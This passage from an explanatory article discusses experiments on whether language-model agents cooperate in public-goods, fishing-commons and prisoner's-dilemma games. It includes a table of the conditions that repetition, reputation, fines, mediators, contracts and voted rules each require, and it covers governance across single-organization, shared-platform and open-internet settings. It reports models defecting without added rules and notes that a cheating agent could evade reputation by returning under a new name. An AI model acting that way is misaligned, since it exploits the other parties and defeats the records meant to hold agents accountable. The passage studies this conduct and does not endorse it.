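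Stable behaviour can still come from habit. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also changed the multiplier from 1.6 to 1.2 and to 2.5, and Llama contributed about 94% of its tokens each time. Each contributed token gives the group a net gain of 0.2 at the lower multiplier and 1.5 at the higher one. An agent that cared about the group might contribute in both cases, but so would one that had learned that contributing is good. A multiplier below 1 would distinguish between them, because contributing would then leave the group with less.

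Gupta and colleagues hid the payoffs partly so that models could not just retrieve a familiar strategy. The agents still knew they were fishing, and some started with an instruction to preserve the lake for future generations. But agents could not rely only on a remembered warning against overfishing, because too much caution could starve the group.

The models in CoopEval also scored best on the prisoner's dilemma, perhaps because it was the game that appeared most often in their training data. Yet without an added rule they defected, which is the textbook prediction for selfish players. They may be reproducing what textbooks say about self-interest as well as lessons about fairness.

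### What each rule needs

The experiments supply, at no cost, conditions that a real system would have to create.

| Rule | Identity that lasts | Visible actions | Enforcer | Agreement before play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Partners must recognize each other | The partner's past choices | None | None |
| Reputation | Agents must keep their names with new partners | Choices made with other partners | None, but someone must keep honest records | None |
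| Fines and rewards | Only within the round | Each member's contribution | Someone to collect the fines | Joining the group |
| Mediator | Only within the round | Who has delegated | A mediator that must follow its published plan | The plan |
| Contract | Long enough to collect payment | Whatever triggers a payment | Someone to collect it | The contract |
| Voted rule | Enough to stop anyone voting twice | How much others take | Members willing to punish | A vote |

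Who can meet these conditions depends on who runs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. In the simplest, one organization governs every agent, so it can provide everything in the table and could also give the agents a team reward.

In the second setting, several organizations use a shared platform under agreed rules. The platform's operator could verify identities, record what each agent does and hold deposits to cover fines or contract payments. That makes contracts and mediators practical if the organizations can agree on the terms. But an operator that sees everyone's choices and acts last has some of the powers of Borah's king. CoopEval's mediators had less opportunity to abuse their power because they published their plans in advance and could not depart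 from them.

The third setting is the open internet, where no central authority governs the agents. Repetition and reputation need no enforcer, but both fail if an agent can change its name. CoopEval's models cooperated more with partners that had no record than with partners that had just cooperated, so an agent that cheated could gain by returning under a new name. Contracts bind only the agents that sign them, and in the token game, users who don't sign take more when the others hold back.
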